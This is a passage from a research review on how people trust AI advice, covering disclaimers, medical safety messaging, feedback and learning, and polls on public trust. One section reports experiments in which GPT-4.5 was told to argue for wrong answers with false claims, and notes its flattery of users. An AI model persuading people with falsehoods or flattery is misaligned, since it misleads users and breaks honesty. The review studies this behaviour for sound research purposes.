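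The experiments were too short to measure whether people become less responsive to disclaimers with repetition. The LSAT and jar questions took a median of under ten minutes, the 18 answers that might contain made-up information took about 16 minutes, and the database students worked on a single assignment. Their results show how people respond the first few times they see a disclaimer in an unfamiliar setting, whereas a daily chatbot user may have seen the same line thousands of times. To measure habituation, a developer could show a disclaimer to a random half of new users for several months, add a few harmless errors to the answers both halves receive, and compare how often each half caught them in the first week and the last.

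### Do disclaimers make an AI seem honest?

A disclaimer could also backfire. Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that some people read a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the AI more because of it. In this study, 52 people gave 378 ratings of short paragraphs about finance, medicine and AI. Some paragraphs had no disclaimer, and others had one in small text at the end, in bold at the end or in a banner at the top.

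The claim about honesty rests on open comments, including one from a participant who said the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Such comments show that some people react this way, but not how common the reaction is. The disclaimer's position had no significant effect on how much participants said it had influenced them, but with fewer than 100 ratings for each position, the study could easily have missed a modest effect. The measure was also doubtful, because participants rated the disclaimer's influence at 3.12 out of 5 when there was no disclaimer, and at between 3.23 and 3.40 when there was one.

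Larger experiments give little support to the idea that admitting doubt raises trust on average. In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, first-person expressions of uncertainty lowered confidence in the AI. Players in the trivia game run by Zhou and colleagues rated the agent that usually sounded unsure as much less competent. In the LSAT experiment, people rated ChatGPT's advice as most helpful when it came without a disclaimer or other change, and in the database course the disclaimer did not significantly affect trust. Villavicencio and colleagues came closest to finding such an effect. Marking uncertain words increased agreement in their experiment, but it did not significantly raise confidence in the AI.

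Research on human advisers suggests that a disclosure can also backfire by making people trust advice less but follow it more. In *The Burden of Disclosure*, Sah, Loewenstein and Cain (2013) studied advisers who admitted a conflict of interest, such as earning more if the client chose one option. The admission lowered trust in the advice but could increase the pressure to follow it, because refusing might look like an accusation of bias. The effect weakened when people could decide in private. Chatbot users usually decide in private and have little reason to worry about offending the adviser, so a disclaimer is less likely to create this pressure.

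### The decline of medical disclaimers

While researchers were testing disclaimers, AI models largely stopped giving them in answers to medical questions. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) put 500 common patient questions to models released between 2022 and 2025, three times each. They counted an answer as having a disclaimer only if it stated that the AI was not a qualified professional or could not replace one.

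| Year of model | Answers with a medical disclaimer |
|---|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

Disclaimer rates varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. The 2022 figure comes from GPT-3.5 Turbo alone. Among the 2024 models, Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2.5%. By 2025 the four models tested had similar rates: 0% for GPT-4.5 and Grok 3, 1.8% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 2.1% for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

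Sharma and colleagues also report that disclaimers became less common in answers to questions about medical images, falling from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure is hard to reconcile with their own results for Gemini 2.0 Flash, which gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image. A simple average over the four 2025 models would be about 10%. The reported decline for written questions does not have this problem.

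More accurate models gave fewer disclaimers with medical images. Using fewer general disclaimers could be reasonable as accuracy improves, because warnings then make people reject more right answers for every error they prevent. The differences between subjects are harder to defend, because over all years disclaimers appeared in 12.6% of answers about mental health but only 4.8% of answers about emergencies and 2.5% of answers about drug safety and interactions, where accepting one wrong answer can do serious harm.

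The count excludes any fixed warning that users may see on a chatbot's own page, because the researchers accessed the models through programming interfaces. It also excludes advice to consult a doctor, because such advice does not mention the AI's limitations.

That second exclusion makes a great difference. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (2026) examined 908 answers that four models gave in July 2025 to real patients' questions about undiagnosed symptoms. In 97% of them, the model indicated that the person should consult a medical professional. Grok 3, which gave no disclaimers in the earlier study, gave an explicit or urgent referral in 89% of its answers. The questions differed, and people with undiagnosed symptoms have more reason to see a doctor than people asking about a drug. Still, the two results are compatible. Models had largely stopped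 describing their own limits but continued to send people to doctors.

A referral can be more useful than a disclaimer because it gives the user a next step. All four models gave more urgent referrals for more urgent cases, so users got some information about their particular question. But three of the models usually referred people to a professional even when a doctor and a psychologist had judged the symptoms suitable for self-care. Users who see that advice after every question may learn to skip it, as they may with disclaimers, though neither study measured how readers responded.

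### Google's health summaries

Google's AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries above its search results, show how people can miss a disclaimer. In February 2026, Gregory reported in the *Guardian* article *Google puts users at risk by downplaying health disclaimers under AI Overviews* that the summaries carried no disclaimer when people first saw medical advice. According to the version in the *Irish Examiner*, the warning appeared only after a user clicked "Show more", below all the extra text and in a smaller, lighter font. It advised users to consult a professional for medical advice or a diagnosis, and added that "AI responses may include mistakes".

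Google did not deny this description of the disclaimer's placement. A spokesperson said it was "inaccurate to suggest that AI Overviews don't encourage people to seek professional medical advice", and that in addition to the disclaimer, the summaries frequently mentioned seeking medical attention in their main text when appropriate. Google's reply was about advice to seek medical care, while its critics were mainly asking for a visible warning about the AI.

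Sharma told the newspaper that an immediate, apparently complete summary reassures people and discourages them from clicking further. Tom Bishop of the blood cancer charity Anthony Nolan wanted the disclaimer at the very top, in the same size type as the advice. They are right that people need to notice the disclaimer, because it cannot influence someone who never opens the part of the page that contains it. But Todkar's small study of placement cannot show whether a prominent disclaimer would lead people to reject the wrong summaries rather than the right ones.

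Google has since removed the summaries from some medical searches. Common Sense Media (2026) reports that in May 2026 Google also added an "Ask Anything" box to the bottom of every AI Overview, where users can start a conversation with its AI. Google could test the critics' proposal by showing the disclaimer at the top to a random share of users and at the bottom to the rest. It could then compare how often each group opened a source after summaries that doctors had judged wrong and after those they had judged right.

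## Do people learn how reliable an AI is by using it?

People can learn how far to rely on an AI if they find out soon after each answer whether it was right, but in everyday use they often don't find out. In experiments without this feedback, students were about as likely to follow a chatbot that had always been wrong as one that had always been right.

### Watching an algorithm make mistakes

Seeing an algorithm's mistakes can make people trust it too little. In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked 361 people to play a university admissions officer and predict how real MBA students had ranked among their classmates, using test scores, work experience and other details from their applications. A statistical model also predicted the rankings. Before the main task, each participant saw the model's results for 15 students, their own results, both, or neither. Participants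 then chose whether their bonus would depend on the model's forecasts or their own for ten more students.

The model beat the participants in this experiment and in four others. People's errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they made forecasts about MBA students, and 90% to 97% larger when they ranked US states by airline passengers. But in all four experiments that varied what people saw, those who had seen the model's results were less likely to bet on it. Across the five experiments, 741 people saw both sets of forecasts, and 83% of them saw the model do better. Even those who saw it do better were less likely to bet on it than people who had never seen it perform, although in one of the four experiments this difference could have been due to chance.

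Confidence ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, help explain the choice. The table compares people who saw no results with people who saw only the model's results or only the human's.

| Task and human forecaster | Confidence in model: saw no results | Confidence in model: saw its results | Confidence in human: saw no results | Confidence in human: saw their results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MBA students, participant's own forecasts | 3.04 | 2.49 | 2.70 | 2.47 |
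| Airline passengers, participant's own forecasts (larger experiment) | 3.75 | 3.34 | 2.92 | 2.78 |
| MBA students, another person's forecasts | 3.30 | 2.86 | 3.11 | 2.79 |

People lost more confidence in the model than in themselves, even though they made bigger mistakes. The difference was smaller when the human forecaster was a stranger, because confidence in the stranger also fell significantly (by 0.32, compared with 0.44 for the model). Some of the leniency towards humans may therefore be leniency towards oneself.

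People may be more forgiving of an algorithm if they can adjust its output. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people were willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could change its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can edit any answer they get, which may be one reason they keep using a tool they know makes mistakes.

### Learning about a chatbot that argues

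The people who watched the statistical model learned the true result after every forecast and saw no arguments for its answers. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an adviser can give arguments and feedback may be missing. In the first experiment, 123 students at a US university answered 30 questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, each with two possible answers, and rated their confidence. One question asked which would be smoother, a billiard ball or the Earth shrunk to the same size. The students got about half right, no better than guessing.

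Each student then discussed five of the questions with GPT-4.5, an LLM made by OpenAI, and answered them again. The researchers told the LLM which answer to argue for and allowed it to make false claims. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time, or never, depending on the student's group. It agreed with the student's original answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in two. After each conversation, students saw the correct answer. In the fifth conversation, the LLM always disagreed with the student, and the researchers recorded whether the student switched to its answer.

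The second experiment repeated this with 128 students who never saw the correct answers. The third randomly assigned 420 students to see the correct answers or not, and left out the chatbot that was right half the time. It also used a harder test of persuasion. In the first two experiments, the fifth question was one the student felt very unsure about. In the third, it was the question the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer.

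| Experiment | Students saw correct answers | Switched after four right answers | Switched after two right, two wrong | Switched after four wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, unsure students | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2, unsure students | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3, confident students | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, confident students | No | 38% | – | 48% |

Students who saw the correct answers relied much more on a chatbot with a good record than on one with a bad record. Students who didn't see the answers made no such distinction. Their reliance was 48% for the chatbot that was always wrong and 38% for the other, but that gap could be due to chance.

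The students in the 67% gave up a correct answer they had been almost sure of because a chatbot that had been right four times in a row argued for a wrong one. Relying on a source with a good record is usually sensible, but people can't tell from the record which answers will be wrong.

Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in chatbots starts high and is lost rather than gained. The first two experiments fit this. Feedback barely changed the share of students who followed the chatbot that had always been right (95% with feedback, 90% without), but it cut the share who followed the one that had always been wrong from 89% to 61%. However, 90% leaves little room for an increase. The third experiment left more room, and feedback raised reliance on the chatbot that was always right by 29 percentage points and lowered reliance on the one that was always wrong by 27. People can evidently gain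 trust as well as lose it, at least on questions where they would otherwise keep their own answer.

Even clear feedback did not always stop people from following bad advice. In the first experiment, 61% switched to the chatbot's answer after seeing it fail four times in a row, although students in this group rated its reliability at only 2.5 out of 7. Jones and colleagues estimate that about 40% of these very unsure students would have switched by chance.

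The chatbot's arguments account for much of its influence. About half the students in the third experiment had no conversation and saw only a message from "The LLM Assistant" stating which answer was correct. Among those who got feedback, 25% followed this message after four right answers and 6% after four wrong ones, far fewer than followed the chatbot in conversation.

### Noticing errors without learning from them

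Students without feedback did notice some of the chatbot's errors. In the second experiment, they estimated that the always-correct chatbot had been wrong less often than the always-incorrect one (3.0 compared with 4.0 on a seven-point scale), but they were equally willing to follow both.

They could also resist a false claim when they were sure of their own answer. Jones and colleagues pooled conversations from all four experiments and estimated that an LLM was about 17 percentage points more persuasive when it argued for the truth than for a falsehood, if people were 90% confident in their original answer. When people were 50% confident, the difference was about 1 point. People tend to ask chatbots about things they don't know, so their own knowledge gives them little protection against false answers.

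Confidence is also a poor substitute for feedback, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who trusts the chatbot less whenever it contradicts a firm belief will sometimes do so when the chatbot is right. Students may have sensed this. Jones and colleagues suggest that they felt sure enough to keep their own answer, but not to conclude that the chatbot was unreliable.

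### Chatbots compared with human advisers

For their fourth experiment, Jones and colleagues recruited 386 US adults online and had some of them act as advisers who, like the LLM, had to argue for an assigned answer. The researchers analysed the decisions of 263 people, all of whom saw the correct answer after each conversation. Across all conversations, these people ended up agreeing with the LLM 83% of the time and with human advisers 65% of the time.

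Perceived authority does not explain this gap, because the researchers called both kinds of adviser "an advisor" and did not say which was which. The advice also differed. The LLM's messages were about four times as long, and it used mathematics in 59% of conversations, compared with 13% for humans. Even when defending the right answer, human advisers made false statements (one said that Mount Everest is less than a mile high) in 35% of conversations, compared with about 5% for the LLM.

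Afterwards, 94% of people who talked to the LLM guessed that it was an AI, so their beliefs about AI could still have influenced them. People who talked to a human guessed wrong about half the time, which allows a rough check. Those who thought their human adviser was an AI switched to its answer about as often as those who thought it was a person.

The adviser's record affected people's decisions more when the adviser was an LLM than when it was a human. On the last question, 90% of people followed an LLM that had been right in every earlier conversation, and 55% followed one that had been right in half. For human advisers, the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could be due to chance. This resembles the earlier finding that people react more to a statistical model's results than to a human's. People may expect a machine to keep performing as it has so far. Alternatively, the human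 advisers may have explained their right answers so badly that they got little credit for them.

These four experiments are limited as evidence about everyday use. The researchers instructed the LLM to mislead people, whereas most errors in ordinary use are unintended, and a real chatbot is rarely wrong four times in a row. Participants earned nothing extra for accuracy. The researchers also excluded anyone who looked things up, which is how many users would discover a mistake. Everyone in the fourth experiment got feedback, so the evidence that people fail to learn without it comes only from students. In the first experiment, the researchers called the LLM only "an advisor", so they did not test how students respond to advice they know comes from an AI.

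### Learning what an AI's confidence means

With enough feedback, people can learn something more useful than a single level of trust. Li and Steyvers (2026), in *Learning to Trust*, showed 200 people a one-second animation of coloured dots, followed by an AI's judgement of which colour had the most dots and its stated confidence. Participants said whether they thought the AI was right and immediately learned if they were correct. There were in fact equal numbers of each colour, so the stated confidence was the only useful clue. The AI was right half the time in every group, but its confidence meant different things:

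| AI's confidence | Participants' accuracy, rounds 1–10 | Participants' accuracy, rounds 41–50 |
|---|---|---|
| Roughly matched its accuracy | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People learned to discount an AI that sounded too sure and to believe one that sounded too hesitant. In the group where high confidence meant the AI was probably wrong, 44% had still not learned the pattern in the last 20 rounds, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups.

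Li and Steyvers describe this learning with a simple model based on log-odds, the logarithm of the ratio of the chance of being right to the chance of being wrong. Log-odds are zero when the chance of being right is 50%.

log-odds that the AI is right, in the user's view = baseline trust + sensitivity × log-odds of the AI's stated confidence

The user adjusts both baseline trust and sensitivity after each answer. For baseline trust, the rule is:

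new baseline trust = old baseline trust + learning rate × (outcome − expected chance of being right)

The outcome is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong. Participants began with an average baseline trust of 0.60, so when the AI's stated confidence was 50%, they expected it to be right about 65% of the time. Suppose the learning rate is 0.2. If the AI is wrong, baseline trust falls by 0.2 × 0.65, or 0.13, and the expected chance of it being right drops to 62%. If the AI is right, baseline trust rises by only 0.2 × 0.35, or 0.07, and the expected chance rises to 66%.

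The error has almost twice the effect of the success because it is more surprising. For someone who expects an AI to be right 95% of the time, an error is 19 times as far from the expectation as a success. This could help explain why people lose confidence so quickly in a machine they expected to be nearly perfect. In the full model, people can also learn at different speeds from right and wrong answers.

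Learning how reliable an AI is is much harder in ordinary chatbot use than in this experiment. Participants got immediate feedback 50 times in about nine minutes, and the AI's confidence was so informative that a perfect learner could have been right 97% of the time. A chatbot's wording is a far weaker clue to its accuracy, and users may never find out whether an answer was right.

### How often studies provide feedback

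Most experiments on AI advice have given people no chance to learn from results. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 74 studies that compared people using an AI with people alone and AIs alone. Only 10 of the studies told participants the correct answers as they went along. The typical study had a single session with 30 questions and no practice.

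Berger and colleagues compared how well people and AI did together with how well the better of the two did alone. A positive score means they did better together. The average score was 0.12 in studies with feedback and −0.17 in studies without it, but the uncertainty was large enough that there may be no real difference. The contrast was clearer when the AI explained its answers, at 0.30 with feedback and −0.31 without. Explanations may help people only once they have learned from results which ones to believe. That would fit the finding by Kim and colleagues, who gave no feedback, that explanations made people more likely to agree with the AI whether it was right or wrong.

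These comparisons are between studies that also differed in other ways. None of the 74 randomly assigned participants to get feedback or not, whereas Jones and colleagues did so in their third experiment. *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment in which an AI judged from images whether people were over 21, adds some support. Participants got no feedback, and on average they did not change how they used the AI's advice as the experiment went on.

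### The mistakes that users catch

Outside the laboratory, users get feedback mainly when they spot an error themselves or suffer its consequences. *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe, 2025) surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about hallucinations, which are plausible but false statements from LLMs. Of the 187 who used LLMs, 68% said they had come across one. Asked how hallucinations had affected their trust, 49% said not at all, 20% said it had fallen slightly and 31% said a lot.

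Some of the users whose trust did not change had been sceptical from the start, so they had not necessarily failed to learn. A few people who had not known about hallucinations seem to have lost trust from reading an example in the survey, rather than from using the AI. One wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust." About 11% said they deliberately adjusted their trust to the situation, such as by trusting the AI less with important decisions.

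More than half of those who had come across hallucinations said they recognised them by the poor quality of the content. A false answer that reads well is harder to catch, so the errors people remember are a biased sample:

apparent error rate = actual error rate × share of errors the user catches

Suppose a nurse uses a chatbot for nursing questions, where she catches most errors, and for tax questions, where she catches few:

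| Subject | Actual error rate | Share of errors caught | Apparent error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nursing | 10% | 80% | 8% |
| Tax | 20% | 10% | 2% |

The chatbot is wrong twice as often about tax as about nursing, but she notices four times as many errors in its nursing answers. If she learns only from the errors she notices, she will trust it more about tax, where it is less reliable.

### Checking in real conversations

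*Signals, Evidence, and Context* examines how often users visibly look for errors in 98,007 real conversations, which users either shared publicly or agreed to let researchers record. An LLM classified users' replies to 368,644 answers that contained a checkable claim or recommendation. Users questioned 28.7% of these answers, either by asking for support, as in "What is your source?", or by disputing them.

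That figure is a minimum for how often people checked, because the records don't show searches or other checks outside the chat. But it overstates how much feedback they got, because asking a chatbot whether it is sure only produces another answer from the system that may have made the mistake. Only 1.46% of the answers contained a link or other source that the user could inspect, although 31.9% referred to research, experts or some other authority.

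If users learned from catching mistakes, they should become more watchful after questioning an answer. There was little consistent sign of this within the same conversation, where the estimated effect was slightly negative overall (−2.9 percentage points) and slightly positive in conversations with at least ten such answers (3.9 points). Across all conversations, users were 25.5 points more likely to question an answer if they had questioned the previous one, but most of this difference arose because some conversations contained far more questioning than others throughout.

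Heavy questioning was most common in conversations about technical problems. Among conversations with at least five checkable answers, users questioned 70% or more of the answers in 14.0% of those about technical help, compared with 5.2% of those about writing. Technical mistakes often have immediate, visible effects, such as a program crashing, while a misleading sentence in a report may cause no visible trouble.

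The records cannot show whether people learn from one conversation to the next, or whether the answers they questioned were wrong. A human reviewer agreed with about nine in ten of the replies that the LLM had labelled as checking or disputing, but nobody measured how many such replies it had missed.

### Weeks and months of use

Programming students get unusually quick feedback on an AI because they can run the code it gives them. *Evolution of Programmers' Trust in Generative AI Programming Assistants* (2025) followed students using Copilot, an AI tool that writes code. Soon after they started, trust had risen for 49.3% of students and fallen for 16.9%. After extended use, 39.4% reported a rise and 36.6% a fall, and fewer reported no change. Students who had used Copilot before the study did not differ significantly from the rest. The study didn't measure accuracy, so it's unclear whether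 the students whose trust fell had become better at judging the tool or had just had bad luck with it.

*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports three surveys of students and staff at a German university institute over about six months. The share who used AI daily rose from 52.4% to 95.7%. Their average rating of AI's reliability went from 4.1 out of 8 to 5.0 and then 4.9. The surveys had only 21, 36 and 23 participants, and people joined and left between them, so these changes could reflect who answered.

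The study also offers weak evidence that heavy users can misjudge hard problems. Participants solved four mathematical problems and could consult ChatGPT. The share of correct answers fell from 95.2% for a simple percentage to 47.8% for a problem that required finding the best solution under several constraints. On that problem, the share of ChatGPT users who believed its solution was correct exceeded the share of participants who answered correctly by 34.6 percentage points. The two shares come from different groups, because only those who consulted ChatGPT rated its solution. With so few people, the size of the gap is imprecise, but it was widest on the problem whose answer users would find hardest to check.

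### When a chatbot corrects itself

A chatbot can also supply the feedback itself, by admitting a mistake. Sen and Lee (2026), in *Correct Yourself, Keep My Trust*, had 120 people chat with "Drew", a friendly chatbot that made small talk and then stated a common health myth, such as that spinach is an exceptionally good source of iron. After more small talk, participants received a correction from Drew, from a web page or from an expert chatbot called "Dr. Kerry". All three reduced belief in the myth about equally well, but they left different impressions of Drew:

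| Who corrected the mistake | Drew's trustworthiness (1 to 7) | Drew's expertise (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Drew | 5.59 | 5.52 |
| Web page | 4.76 | 4.78 |
| Dr. Kerry | 4.79 | 4.72 |

Several participants took the self-correction as a sign of honesty. Sen and Lee conclude that it repaired the error without damaging Drew's credibility, but their experiment can't establish this. Every participant received a correction, and nobody rated Drew before the mistake or used a version that made no mistake. Drew's ratings may have fallen in all three groups, and fallen least in the group where it corrected itself.

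A chatbot that reliably finds its own mistakes deserves more trust than one that doesn't. But in this experiment, the researchers planned both the mistake and the correction. The higher ratings would be a problem if people also gave them to a chatbot that corrected only a few of its errors, or that apologised and changed a right answer because the user objected.

In the experiments by Jones and colleagues, when an LLM backed down, it had nearly always been defending a false answer. It gave up its assigned position in 8.0% of the conversations where that position was false, and in only 1 of the 1,467 where it was true. A user could have learned to treat backing down as a sign of error, but the sign was missing from most of the conversations in which the LLM defended a false answer.

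### When the system changes

People who have learned to judge a model by such clues may have to start again when the developer releases a new one. GPT-4.5 was no longer available when Jones and colleagues ran their fourth experiment, so they had to use GPT-5. On the same set of questions, GPT-4.5 had backed down in 4.6% of conversations where it defended a false answer, while GPT-5 never did. GPT-5 also flattered people in 8% of conversations, compared with 40% for GPT-4.5.

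Improvements in accuracy create a similar problem. Suppose three quarters of a user's questions are easy and one quarter are hard, and the user has correctly learned that the old model was right 75% of the time overall. Then a better model replaces it:

| | Easy questions | Hard questions | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model's accuracy | 85% | 45% | 75% |
| New model's accuracy | 98% | 65% | 90% |

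If the user still expects 75%, their trust is now 23 percentage points too low for easy questions and 10 points too high for hard ones. Learning the new average of 90% would reduce the first error to 8 points but increase the second to 25. The user needs to learn separately about each kind of question, which takes more feedback.

Better models also make that feedback slower to collect. The students who saw correct answers needed only four conversations to distinguish a chatbot that was always right from one that was always wrong, but real changes in accuracy are much smaller. A user would have to check about 240 answers to have an 80% chance of detecting that a model's accuracy had risen from 90% to 95%. At one answer a day, this would take eight months, and the developer might have replaced the model by then.

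Li and Steyvers kept the AI's behaviour the same for all 50 rounds, so their experiment doesn't show how quickly people adjust to a change. Researchers could switch to a more accurate AI halfway through such an experiment, tell only some participants, and see whether those participants adjusted faster.

Too little trust in AI may last longer than too much. A person who relies on a chatbot too heavily keeps using it and will probably run into some of its mistakes. A person who gave up on chatbots after a bad answer in 2023 gets no new evidence and may go on judging today's systems by the one they used then.

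## How has public trust in AI moved since 2022?

Between 2025 and 2026, Americans' trust in information from AI hardly changed, but many more of them came to expect harm from AI. Their trust in businesses that use AI rose until 2025 and then slipped. Chatbot use grew quickly throughout, but public trust in AI has not grown much.

### What the surveys ask

Surveys about trust in AI cover the information it provides, the companies that make or use it, and its effects on society. Questions about that information come closest to measuring perceived authority.

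Answers also depend heavily on the wording. Quinnipiac University (2026) asked Americans in March 2026 whether AI would do more good or more harm in their daily lives, and 34% said more good. A survey that May by Gallup and Bentley University, described in Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), also let people answer that AI does equal amounts of harm and good. Just over half chose that answer, and only 9% said more good. The 25-point difference in the share saying "more good" is larger than any change in trust described below, so a trend is believable only if the question stayed the same.

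Poll results also depend on how pollsters recruit people. Roser (2026), in *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive*, compared five US surveys that recruited people at random. Roser excluded polls of volunteers, which can be very inaccurate. In one volunteer poll, 20% of Americans under 30 agreed that the Holocaust was a myth. When Pew Research Center asked a randomly recruited panel the same question, 3% agreed.

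The table covers survey questions that pollsters asked more than once. The international figures come from annual polls by Ipsos, reported in Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

| Subject | Series | Latest sample | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's information | Quinnipiac University, 2025 and 2026 | 1,397 US adults, March 2026 | Can trust it most or almost all of the time: 22%, then 21% |
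| Businesses' use of AI | Gallup, 2023 to 2026 | 3,270 US adults, May 2026 | Trust businesses some or a lot: 31% in 2025, 27% in 2026 |
| Harm and good | Gallup, 2023 to 2026 | 3,270 US adults, May 2026 | AI does more harm than good: 40% in 2023, 31% in 2025, 39% in 2026 |
| Feelings about AI products | Ipsos, 2022 to 2025 | 23,216 adults in 30 countries, March and April 2025 | AI makes me nervous: 39% in 2022, 52% in 2025 |

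These polls are repeated cross-sections, meaning pollsters question a new sample each time instead of following the same people. The totals therefore can't show who changed their minds or why. When trust falls from 31% to 27%, for example, some people may have gained trust while a larger number lost it.

### Trust in AI's information

Quinnipiac's two polls, nearly a year apart, show how differently the answers can move:

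| Americans who... | April 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| can trust AI's information most or almost all of the time | 22% | 21% |
| can hardly ever trust it | 24% | 27% |
| have used AI to research a topic | 37% | 51% |
| expect AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives | 44% | 55% |
| expect AI to reduce job opportunities | 56% | 70% |

With samples of about 1,400, chance can produce a difference of three points. The share who trusted AI's information most of the time therefore did not measurably change, and even the rise in the share answering "hardly ever" could be noise. The increases in use, expected harm and worry about jobs are all far too large to be due to chance.

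In Ipsos polls reported by Stanford HAI, the share of people who trust AI not to discriminate against any group was 56% in 2023, 54% in 2024 and 55% in 2025. This question concerns bias rather than accuracy. The set of countries surveyed changed over those years, so differences this small are weak evidence of a change in trust.

Surveys find more trust in AI when they count people who have only "some" trust. In November 2025, the research organisation NORC asked 1,090 US adults how much they trusted information provided by AI. NORC's *AI Adoption Report* (2026) puts the total at 50%, made up of 45% who had "some" trust and 5% who had "a lot". Trust was much more common among heavier users. 80% of people who used AI daily in their personal lives trusted it, compared with 73% of weekly users, 56% of occasional users and 20% of people who never used it. NORC suggests that using AI builds confidence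 in it, but the same pattern would appear if people who already trusted AI chose to use it more. NORC asked about trust only once, so its survey can't show which came first.

People trust AI less when the subject is news. The Reuters Institute's *Emerging uses of AI chatbots for news* (2026), which draws on an international survey, found that 20% of people trust news from chatbots, while 37% trust most news most of the time. Trust in news from chatbots was 44% among chatbot users and 17% among everyone else. Those two figures average to 20% only if about one person in nine is a user, so "users" probably means the 10% who get news from chatbots each week, rather than everyone who uses ChatGPT. In the UK, only 6% of people trusted chatbots' answers, according to Press Gazette's (2026) report on the same research.

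Simon gives a much higher figure from the Institute's separate survey of nine countries, where 72% of people who had used AI for news trusted what they got. The difference in countries could explain some of the gap. People may also trust answers they asked for themselves more than "news from AI chatbots" in general.

People's trust in the AI-written answers above search results depends on the topic. Many people told the Reuters Institute in 2025 that they treat these answers as a starting point and check other sources on health or politics. They may check less often than they say, since many participants in an experiment by Yazan and colleagues never opened an ordinary web page.

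### AI compared with people

Gallup also asked Americans in 2023 and 2026 whether AI does certain tasks better than people, worse, or about as well. This is the closest a survey comes to measuring an authority premium, because respondents have to compare AI with people.

Americans in 2026 still rated AI below people on every task, although their ratings had moved slightly in AI's favour. The share who said AI performs worse than people fell by seven percentage points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice, but hardly changed for recommending whom to hire. Nearly all of the shift was to "about as well" rather than "better". The exception was homework, where the share who thought AI was better at helping students rose from 26% to 29%.

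Perceived authority therefore seems to have grown a little while general feelings about AI grew no warmer. The direction agrees with Li and colleagues' estimate that acceptance of AI relative to humans has risen slowly over successive years of experiments. But Gallup's respondents compared two imagined advisers rather than the same advice labelled as coming from AI or from people, and "people" could mean a doctor to one respondent and a neighbour to another.

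Some of the shift may be justified, because AI systems improved greatly between 2023 and 2026, and anyone whose trust matched the systems' abilities would have come to trust them more. A five-point change on medical advice looks small compared with that improvement, though the survey doesn't show how accurate people's opinions were to begin with.

### Trust in companies

Gallup asks how much people trust businesses to use AI responsibly. In 2026, 27% had at least some trust, down from 2025 but still somewhat above 2023 and 2024. The change was sharpest among adults under 30, where the share with at least some trust fell from 30% to 20% in a year and the share with none rose from 29% to 41%. A ten-point fall would rarely happen by chance, even if Gallup surveyed only 400 young adults each year.

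Pew's question is about US companies that develop and use AI. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026), a survey of 5,119 adults that February, found that 59% had little or no confidence in these companies to act responsibly, exactly as in 2024. The unchanged total conceals movement in opposite directions:

| Little or no confidence in... | All, 2024 | All, 2026 | Republicans, 2024 | Republicans, 2026 | Democrats, 2024 | Democrats, 2026 |
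|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US companies to develop and use AI responsibly | 59% | 59% | 60% | 53% | 59% | 65% |
| the US government to regulate AI effectively | 62% | 67% | 70% | 61% | 54% | 74% |

The obvious explanation for the reversal on government is that a Republican president replaced a Democratic one between the two surveys. Politics may also have affected answers about companies, since the parties' views of them moved in the same directions by smaller amounts. Chatbots' accuracy could not easily explain why Republicans became more confident and Democrats less.

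Answers to other questions about companies are similarly mixed. In Quinnipiac University's polls, the share who said that the people leading AI development do not represent their interests rose from 37% to 47%. Most of that increase came from people who had previously said they didn't know enough to judge, and the share who felt represented stayed at 5%. In Ipsos's international surveys, the share who trusted that companies using AI would protect their personal data was 50% in 2023, 47% in 2024 and 48% in 2025.

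### Expectations for society

Pew has the longest American survey series on general attitudes to AI. Since November 2021, it has asked whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited. In June 2026, 52% of 3,488 adults were more concerned and 9% more excited, a ratio of more than five to one, up from about two to one in 2021. Roser notes that the wording of the first survey differed slightly, because it defined AI and used the phrase "artificial intelligence computer programs", but Pew treats the results as one trend.

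Other polls do not show a steady decline. The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good was about the same in 2026 as in 2023, after dipping in between. In Quinnipiac's polling, the share expecting more harm rose by 11 points, but the share expecting more good fell by only four. The share with no answer fell by the other seven. Many people may have been forming a first opinion rather than giving up a favourable one.

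Opinion can also become more favourable. Navigator Research's *Americans Are Divided on AI but Few Approve of Trump’s Handling* (2026) reports that the share of Americans who viewed AI favourably rose from 42% to 46% in the month to early October 2026, while the share who viewed it unfavourably fell from 51% to 45%. A change over one month could easily be temporary.

In the international surveys, hope and anxiety about AI have both increased since 2022. The share of people who said AI products made them nervous rose from 39% in 2022 to 52% in 2023 and has stayed close to that level. The share who thought the benefits outweighed the drawbacks rose from 52% in 2022 to 59% in 2025. These results are compatible, since the same person can find AI both useful and worrying.

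### Young adults

Young Americans use AI more than older ones. In NORC's survey, 73% of adults under 30 used it at least occasionally in their personal lives, compared with 50% of those aged 60 or over. They are also more pessimistic about it, but not about its information:

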